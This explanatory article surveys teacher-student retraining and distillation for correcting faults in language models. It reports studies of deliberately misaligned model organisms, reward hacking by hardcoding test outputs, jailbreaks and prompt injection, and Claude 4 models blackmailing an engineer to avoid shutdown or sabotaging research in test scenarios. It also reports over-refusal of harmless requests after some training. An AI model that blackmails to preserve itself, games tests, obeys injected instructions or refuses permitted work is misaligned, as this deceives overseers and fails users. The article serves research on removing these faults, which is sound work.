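# Teacher-student retraining for correcting unwanted behaviour in trained models

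## What a teacher is and what retraining with one changes

Teacher-student retraining is a way to correct a trained AI model by training it further to copy a better source of behaviour, called the teacher. The model being corrected is the student. The teacher is often another model, but it can also be a collection of answers that people have written or selected, a version of the student from before the fault appeared, or the student itself running with extra instructions. Developers use the method when they want to remove a habit from a model that is otherwise worth keeping.

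### Probabilities and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text so far is called the prefix, and a complete response produced this way is called a rollout. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it.

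A behaviour is therefore a matter of degree. If a model answers a dangerous request in one rollout out of five, those answers have a total probability of 0.2, and correcting the model means moving that probability to other responses. A test of a few hundred rollouts will usually miss a response with a probability of one in ten thousand.

Models get their general abilities from pre-training, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how they respond to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers, token by token. The other two are mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, called rollouts, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores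 reflect what people like in preference tuning, while in RL with verifiable rewards they come from a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. All of this training adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights, so a change meant for one behaviour can easily disturb another.

### The faults, and how researchers reproduce them

The most familiar fault is harmful compliance, where a model answers requests it should refuse. Researchers measure it by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. A model shows sycophancy, or flattery, when it confirms a wrong answer proposed by the user. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests for this with problems where, for example, the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). It also trains a model on five ways of cheating at tasks, including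 writing the expected test results directly into a program and picking a favourable grader.

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a planted trigger is in the input. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, without such a trigger. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, fine-tuned a model only on insecure code, and it then answered a remark about boredom by suggesting expired medications. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and reports that experts surveyed before the first publication on the effect had not expected it. Unwanted behaviour also includes lost skills, since further training can wear away an ability that the developers wanted to keep.

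Faults that arise naturally make poor test cases because nobody knows exactly what caused them or how far they reach. So researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular fault. A team at Anthropic made the case for them in the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, arguing in part that researchers can properly test a remedy only on a fault they know exists. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a speaker compared the practice to studying a disease in mice.

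For example, He and colleagues built one of their organisms by adding a cue to 80% of a set of multiple-choice questions, then training the model on reasoning that followed the cue. One cue stated that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as E, where E was wrong. They measured the exploit rate, which is the share of questions that the model gets right without a cue but answers with the planted wrong answer when the cue is added. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1% before this training to 70.3% after it.

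A model organism can be a bad stand-in for a real faulty model if it was trained crudely. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two organisms that each showed their planted habit 71% of the time. One chatted normally, but the other repeated itself. In another set of released organisms, chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with tools for reading a model's internals, but the problem plausibly extends to remedies. Retraining may look good on a damaged organism partly because it repairs the damage done by crude training.

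### From compression to correction

Teacher-student training began as a way to make models smaller. Averaging the predictions of many networks works better than using one, but takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a single small network to reproduce the combined networks' probabilities and called this distillation. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, traces the term to their paper and notes that the method resembles an earlier one by Bucilă and colleagues.

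Distillation worked because the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than it gives to a carrot. The plain label "BMW" leaves out these differences. Hinton and colleagues called the full set of probabilities soft targets, and they flattened them with a setting called temperature so that the small values had more influence on training. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained on plain labels made 146 errors and a large one made 67. The small network made 74 when it also learned from the large one's soft targets.

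A student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after an adjustment to one number, its built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned to recognise them from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, such as a 2 that looks a little like a 3. A student can therefore learn things from its teacher that appear nowhere in the training examples, and these may include the teacher's faults.

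Lambert notes that people commonly use "distillation" for any training of a language model on a stronger model's outputs, even when those outputs are only text. In the strict sense, the student learns the teacher's probabilities over possible next tokens. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers used newer forms of strict distillation.

The teacher does not have to be larger than the student, which makes it possible to use the procedure for repairs. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed distillation as protection against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives a clear example for language models. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, and the model's score on a test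 of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat data was mixed into the training, the score fell only to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised it to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. The teacher was the same size as the student and had far less information about the documents, but it was better at following instructions.

### Measuring the gap between student and teacher

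To match a teacher's probabilities, training needs a number for how far away the student is. The usual choice is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q can change the value. Forward KL puts the teacher first, and reverse KL puts the student first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) labels them "teacher-to-student" and "student-to-teacher" respectively.

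Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the student mostly gives the wrong one:

| Reply | Student | Teacher | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.071 | 2.489 |
| Acceptable | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.153 | −0.320 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.038 | −0.024 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.119 | 2.145 |

Forward KL is about 1.1 nats and reverse KL about 2.1 because they weight the replies differently. The student is 35 times as likely as the teacher to give the unwanted reply, and the natural logarithm of 35 is about 3.56. Reverse KL multiplies this logarithm by the student's probability of giving that reply, 0.70, so the unwanted reply dominates the total. Forward KL weights the same reply by the teacher's probability, 0.02, so almost all of its total comes from the acceptable reply, which the student gives too rarely.

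The gap between forward and reverse KL widens as the teacher's probability for the unwanted reply shrinks. If that probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the difference goes to the acceptable reply, forward KL rises only to 1.23, while reverse KL rises to 5.36. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that, under reverse KL, the student's probability must be low wherever the teacher's approaches zero, or the loss becomes large. According to the same paper, the two directions become equivalent when the teacher spreads its probability almost evenly over the options.

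Reverse KL pushes hard against replies the student already gives but does little to introduce one it almost never gives, and this weakness matters for correction. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives how strongly each direction pushes on the student's score for an option. If s is the student's probability and t is the teacher's, the forward push is s − t and the reverse push is s · [log(s/t) − KL], where KL is the reverse total. For the acceptable reply in the table, these come to −0.65 and −0.86. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the sign, so both raise it. But if the student gave the acceptable reply a probability of only 0.001 and the unwanted one 0.949, the forward push would be −0.90 and the reverse push only about −0.01, because the reverse push is multiplied by s.

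A version of the reverse method that needs less computation uses only the option the student happened to produce. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out another drawback of this version. Pushing down the unwanted reply raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the student's own probabilities. In the example, the acceptable reply's score rises five times as much as that of "anything else" because the student started with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05, and the teacher's 0.90 does not affect this step.

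In practice, training usually makes these comparisons one token at a time, over the whole vocabulary, and averages them across the text. Lambert shows that when the example answers come from a fixed teacher, the ordinary SFT loss equals forward KL plus a constant, so training a student to imitate the teacher's written answers pushes forward KL down.

### Four choices that separate the methods

The choice of teacher limits what the student can gain. A stronger model can supply answers the student has never produced, while an earlier version of the student can restore only what that version could do. Using the student itself as the teacher, given extra instructions, falls between these two, since the instructions may bring out behaviour that it can already produce but seldom does.

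Developers also decide whether to train on text written by the teacher or by the student. If the teacher wrote it, the student is trained only on prefixes that the teacher would produce. A student that makes a mistake in the third line of a proof must then continue from a prefix unlike any in its training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score text that the student wrote.

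A student can be trained to match the teacher's words or its probabilities, depending partly on which are available. Song and Zheng describe a written answer as a single example, whereas a probability distribution also scores the alternatives that weren't written. A teacher available only as a text service may not provide those probabilities. People often use forward KL divergence with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations on small models and found that the direction of KL affected accuracy on the trained task more clearly than the source of the text did.

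The last choice is which weights the student starts from. Hinton and colleagues wanted a new, smaller network. A developer correcting a fault normally starts from the faulty model, as He and colleagues did with their suppression methods, because its weights also contain everything worth keeping. But those weights may retain the ability to produce the fault even after it stops appearing in the outputs.

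### Three measures of success

He and colleagues judge a correction by immediate removal, durability and preserved ability. Immediate removal is how much of the unwanted behaviour is gone when retraining ends, and it can be badly misleading on its own. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, they tried gradient ascent, which trains a model away from examples of its own bad answers. The exploit rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the questions with cues was 0.7%, compared with 42.9% before anyone tampered with the model. The retrained model rarely chose either the planted answers or the right ones. SFT on honest worked answers left a higher exploit rate, 3.9%, but the model got 45.6% of the same questions right, which is evidence of preserved ability.

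Durability is how well the correction survives further training. He et al. measured it in two ways: by training the corrected model on unrelated reasoning problems, and by training it again on the data that had caused the fault, which is called a relearning test. After SFT had lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate to 5.9%, training on 2,000 examples, most of them cheating, raised it back to 35.5%. This rise does not prove that the old habit had survived the correction, since the same data had been enough to create it in the first place. Comparisons with other methods under the same test, or with a model that never had the fault, are more informative.

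## Training on answers written or chosen by a teacher

The simplest way to use a teacher is to collect prompts on which the student misbehaves, have the teacher answer them well, and fine-tune the student on those answers. Developers need only the teacher's text, not its output probabilities. The main weakness is that no one can collect answers to every prompt that might bring out a fault, so the method works only if training on the chosen prompts also improves the student's responses to the rest.

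### Building the training set

Retraining begins with prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated this step with an AI agent that needs only one example of the behaviour. The agent proposes hypotheses about the kinds of prompt that cause it, each a small change to an earlier hypothesis. For each hypothesis, the system generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless lookalikes. For sycophancy, a typical harmful prompt is a conversation in which the user rejects a correct answer, and in the harmless version the user rejects a wrong one. The student trains on both because it could otherwise learn to contradict users even when they are right.

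People can write the answers, but in recent work a model usually does, often with extra instructions that the developers delete from the prompt before training. A filter then removes bad answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reproduce a recipe against lying. Its filter accepts an answer only if it states the known fact, does not open with hedging and is more than a bare refusal. Filters can catch only what is visible in the text, and students can inherit teacher traits that are not visible there.

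Developers usually also add ordinary conversations to the training data to protect the student's other skills. Zhang and colleagues used answers the student gave before the repair for this purpose.

### What the fine-tuning changes

SFT minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ₍ₓ,ₐ₎ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | x, a₍<ₜ₎).

Here D is the set of examples, x is a prompt and a is the teacher's answer. The token at position t is aₜ, the part of the answer before it is a₍<ₜ₎, and π_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to aₜ. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's answer. The sum includes only answer tokens, so the student uses the prompt as context but does not learn to write it.

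Each term treats the teacher as certain, with t = 1 for the written token and t = 0 for every other. The forward push s − t is therefore s − 1 for the written token, which raises its score, and s for any other, which lowers it. Suppose a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the student opens its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.1. A training answer that opens with "No" produces pushes of 0.7 on "Yes" and −0.9 on "No", so "Yes" becomes less likely and "No" more likely. If the student already opened with "No" 99% of the time, the push on "No" would be only −0.01, which is why developers look for prompts on which the student fails. However, this training answer does not directly train the student to recover once it has written "Yes, 8 is".

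Preference training uses bad answers by raising the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one. But it can move behaviour in the wrong direction. In one published case, it cut refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researcher who proposed the recipe against lying cited this case as a reason for choosing SFT instead.

### Reversing emergent misalignment with 120 examples

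A small number of good answers can be enough to repair a model. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made models with emergent misalignment and then repaired one of them. They had GPT-4o answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results. They similarly made other models from wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

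The team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers for malicious or illegal content. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and one trained on subtly wrong health advice did so 61.5% of the time.

To repair the insecure-code model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it again, four examples at a time. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault.

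| Examples seen | Misaligned answers, secure code | Misaligned answers, health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer, so the examples did not have to match the fault to remove the broad misbehaviour. The choice of examples mattered more for the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which was less common in the copy repaired with secure code than in the copy repaired with health advice. On a wider set of 179 prompts, every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

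To find out why so few examples had such a wide effect, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components called features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The team looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. The most important one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the toxic persona. Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

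Adding the feature to the original model, before any change to its weights, also made the model better at predicting the wrong answers in the advice datasets. Turning up one general feature is therefore a quick way to fit wrong answers in any field, but it also brings much other bad behaviour. Training on correct answers on any subject plausibly turns the same feature back down, which would explain why health advice could repair a fault that came from code.

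However, the feature did not return to its original level in the copy repaired with health advice. It also rose in models trained on data with only 5% wrong answers, while their misalignment scores were still 0%. The 44 questions evidently do not detect some changes inside a model.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that models fine-tuned on good data after bad data looked aligned on standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad data. Diluting the bad data had the same weakness. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when told to format their responses as Python strings. The low percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence about coding-like questions, though they are good evidence about ordinary ones. SFT repairs also tend to survive later training less well than some alternatives.

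### Showing good conduct and explaining it

Developers of deployed models usually don't know exactly which examples caused a fault, as the OpenAI team did. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

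They tried to fill the gap by retraining Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
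| The same, with ethical reasoning, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first experiments used training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the score of the preference model then used in training worked even worse, probably because that model was a poor judge of such situations.

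The researchers next changed how Claude wrote the answers. They added instructions to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and later deleted these instructions. The assistant had also behaved well in the earlier transcripts, but now it spent more of its answer explaining why. In one earlier transcript, it had ruled out sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two, after mostly weighing its assigned goals. After training on the new answers, the misconduct rate was about 3%.

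Training on data this similar to the tests made the test score less informative. The plainer data lowered misconduct in the test scenarios but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on scenarios of this type and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

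The advice dataset is the best evidence in the study that good answers can generalize. In this dataset, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. The conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader audit.

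Most of the effect came from the quality of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, in its context. When the team skipped this rewriting, misconduct after training was 19%. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

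Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right, because demonstrations alone are often insufficient. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this conclusion, since the conduct was good in both datasets and repeating some measurements with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results. But the added instructions may also have changed the tone and content of the answers, and the rewriting certainly could have. Training on reasons is a likely cause of the improvement, but the experiments do not separate its effect from those of these other changes.

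The team also trained models on documents instead of answers, including invented articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, written without a focus on blackmail. A large, well-built set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

### Agents that search for a recipe

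These results make it hard to predict which dataset will work, so developers have to try many. Two systems from 2026 used AI agents to do that search.

In A3, one agent writes prompts over ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses per round. The system holds back about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to differ from the rest, to test generalization. A second agent fine-tunes the student up to 30 times, adjusting settings such as the learning rate and the share of ordinary data after each attempt. The aim is to bring the failure rate below 5% while losing no more than 1% on general ability tests and keeping needless refusals and objections to a minimum.

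After this training, Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the held-back kinds of sycophancy prompt and wrongly resisted 1.1% of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler recipe against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that produced the worst answers, rewrote those answers and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten versions. The failure rate was 12.7% on held-back kinds of prompt and 19% on new prompts of the kinds used in training.

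On an independent sycophancy test, using prompts the system did not write, A3 reduced the rate of sycophancy from 68% to 42%, though it remained common. On an independent test of political neutrality, where higher is better, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.

How well the recipe worked also depended on the student model. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with the settings that had suited Qwen, its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data, but sycophancy then fell by only slightly more than two percentage points.

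Chen and colleagues ran a much larger search in August 2026, covering ten faults in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier work, propose a recipe, train the student for about 30 minutes on one GPU and share the result with the others.

The score was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a recipe closed. On a single benchmark this is (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The study combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

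| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
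| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for correcting seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best recipe beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea scored 10% and the agents' best recipe 67%; on sycophancy, the scores were 12% and 26%. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their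 own, in 30 runs of each kind.

For all ten faults, the top recipe also improved the student on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected recipes still worked when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these recipes did well in most conversations with Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents situations to draw out bad behaviour.

The claim that the recipes preserved general ability is weaker. A recipe failed the check only if scores dropped by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported recipes, and for five of them they fell by between 9.5 and 12 points.

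### Whose answers the successful recipes used

Chen and colleagues barred the agents from taking training data from themselves or from any model stronger than the student. About 74% of the 1,601 recipes therefore used the student's own outputs, usually combined with templates and public datasets.

The best recipe against deception was plain SFT on the student's own answers, with Gemma-2-2B as the student. Some examples take a neutral question the student has already answered, add pressure such as an offer of $200 to say what the user wants to hear, and train the student to give the same answer. Others put a false statement in the prompt, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and train the student to correct it. Each of these is paired with an otherwise identical prompt containing a true statement, so the student cannot succeed by contradicting every statement.

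SFT did far worse against sycophancy. The team repeated that search with restrictions on what the agents could do. With SFT alone, the best recipe closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could build their own data and 6.0% when they could use only public answers. When agents could also train the student to match the probabilities of a teacher made from it, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no added restrictions it was 26.4%, and the winning recipe used a teacher whose internal activity the agents had pushed away from sycophancy. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes this technique as a way to get cleaner training examples than prompting gives. The comparison covers one small model with a single run per condition, but the difference between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

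An early experiment on a much stronger student gave a more favourable result. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only its initial alignment training. Sonnet 5 could not change the training method. Its best dataset, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the 65% figure probably makes the dataset look better than it is.

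None of the other repairs is reported to have depended on a stronger teacher either. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers that repaired a faulty GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the advice that improved Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the writer of A3's corrected answers. Where the writer is known, the student or its earlier version could already produce good answers under the right conditions. Training made it do so more often, which is easier than teaching it something new.

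### When the answers do not carry over

A recipe that works on one test of a fault can fail on another. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the student got worse. For jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning recipes barely changed the average score on unseen ones. The successful searches had to improve results on several different tests at once, and this requirement probably explains much of their success.

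Training can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. In a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, the most effective training against ten faults scored 48 out of 100, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest score without this side effect was 21.6. Testing only on harmful prompts would have missed the extra refusals and made the first method look better.

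Training on correct answers can make a student worse. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned answers 7.3% of the time, including unprompted suggestions of suicide. Training it on correct health advice written by GPT-4o lowered this rate to 0.0%. After training on correct code, the rate was 6.0% in one test and 9.4% in another. Training on harmless Python functions written by people raised it to 18.9%.

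The team suspected that the problem came partly from training on text unlike what the model would write. They tested this on the ordinary GPT-4o, which became slightly incoherent and misaligned after training on some human-written data. Having GPT-4o minimally edit a set of human-written C# code before training reduced misaligned answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and incoherent ones from 8.1% to 3.3%. The same editing barely helped on a set of questions and answers, where misaligned answers fell from 7.4% to 6.8%.

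## Having the teacher score the student's own text

Fine-tuning on written answers gives a student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, such as starting a reply to the greatest-common-divisor question with "Yes, 8 is". On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write the response and the teacher score every token. Thinking Machines Lab compares learning from a teacher's text to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

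### How small errors add up

The argument for training on the student's own text is older than language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, including one that steered a car in a racing game. If a program is trained only on good driving, most of its examples come from the middle of the track. One steering error can put it near the edge, where it has few examples to follow and is likely to make another.

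Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

One factor of T appears because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because that mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 extra mistakes in 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing.

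This is a worst case, but errors do build up in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 29 with the same numbers. The formula fits a chain of two-way choices in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. If the same predictor always received the correct previous output, it would average one mistake in 100 steps.

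A better bound holds if the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uεT.

In the example, the second bound allows one extra mistake if u is 1 and five if u is 5, instead of 100. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is impossible to undo, and then the second bound is no better than the first. The improvement therefore depends on an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

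Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reach a low error rate in the learner's own situations:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner on the recording.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.
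5. After enough rounds, keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor learner would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better one never reaches.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of these learners satisfies the better bound, apart from a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best single learner on all the situations collected, so it is small only if some learner can imitate the expert well across all of them. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and training large neural networks does not meet that condition. For language models, the theory is a good reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

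### Turning the teacher's probabilities into rewards

Writing a response fits this description. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and T can be many thousands. Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to language models. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL over whole responses. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each prefix, and lets developers choose the divergence and the share of training text that comes from the student.

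Thinking Machines Lab's version, which is typical of later work, repeats four steps:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher reads each response once, which gives its own log-probability for every token the student wrote.
3. The software gives each token the reward rₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where π_T is the teacher, π_θ the student, x the prompt and yₜ the token.
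4. Training changes the student's weights to make tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The teacher generates no text, which saves compute, and it can score a response before the student has finished it. Ordinary RL usually gives the whole response one score, which does not identify which step was wrong.

In the earlier three-reply example, if each reply counts as one token, the reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

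| Reply sampled | How often | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 70% | log(0.02/0.70) = −3.56 |
| Acceptable | 25% | log(0.90/0.25) = 1.28 |
| Anything else | 5% | log(0.08/0.05) = 0.47 |

The average reward is −2.145, the negative of the reverse KL in the earlier table, so raising the average reward lowers reverse KL. The penalty on the unwanted reply shrinks as that reply becomes rarer and reaches zero when its probability matches the teacher's, 0.02, so a perfectly trained student would still give the unwanted reply 2% of the time.

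Thinking Machines Lab scores each token without regard to the tokens after it, and found no practical benefit in counting them. Counting them can even cause harm, according to Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* With a whole-response objective, a token also gains or loses according to how closely the two models agree on the rest of the response. They prove that this has the same effect as replacing the teacher's probability for each token v with a new one proportional to

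π_T(v) · exp(−K(v)),

where K(v) is the reverse KL over everything that follows v. Suppose a teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5% of the time and otherwise answers it. Refusals are short and much alike, so K might be 0.5 nats after the start of a refusal and 5 nats after the start of an answer. The student's target for refusing then rises from 17.5% to 95%.

Strauss and colleagues saw much the same result in practice. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of the harmless requests in a safety dataset. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained with the whole-response objective refused nearly all of them, while students trained token by token did not. The first student would have had an excellent score on a test containing only harmful requests.

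### Results on mathematics

Most experiments with the method use mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained six of its smaller models in two phases, first on text written by larger models and then by on-policy distillation. In one comparison, a model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after the first phase. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800.

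Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software, and on-policy distillation raised a student's score from 60% to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the answers is counted. It extrapolated well beyond its data to get that estimate, and neither comparison includes the computation used to train the teacher. The saving is still large, but both students had already learned from a great deal of teacher-written text, so the results do not show that on-policy distillation can replace training on such text.

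### Passing safety from one model to another

The best evidence on safety comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. SafeLM's developers built safety into its pre-training by rephrasing mildly unsafe web pages and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Its safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but it is a weak model. After ordinary post-training, it scored 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

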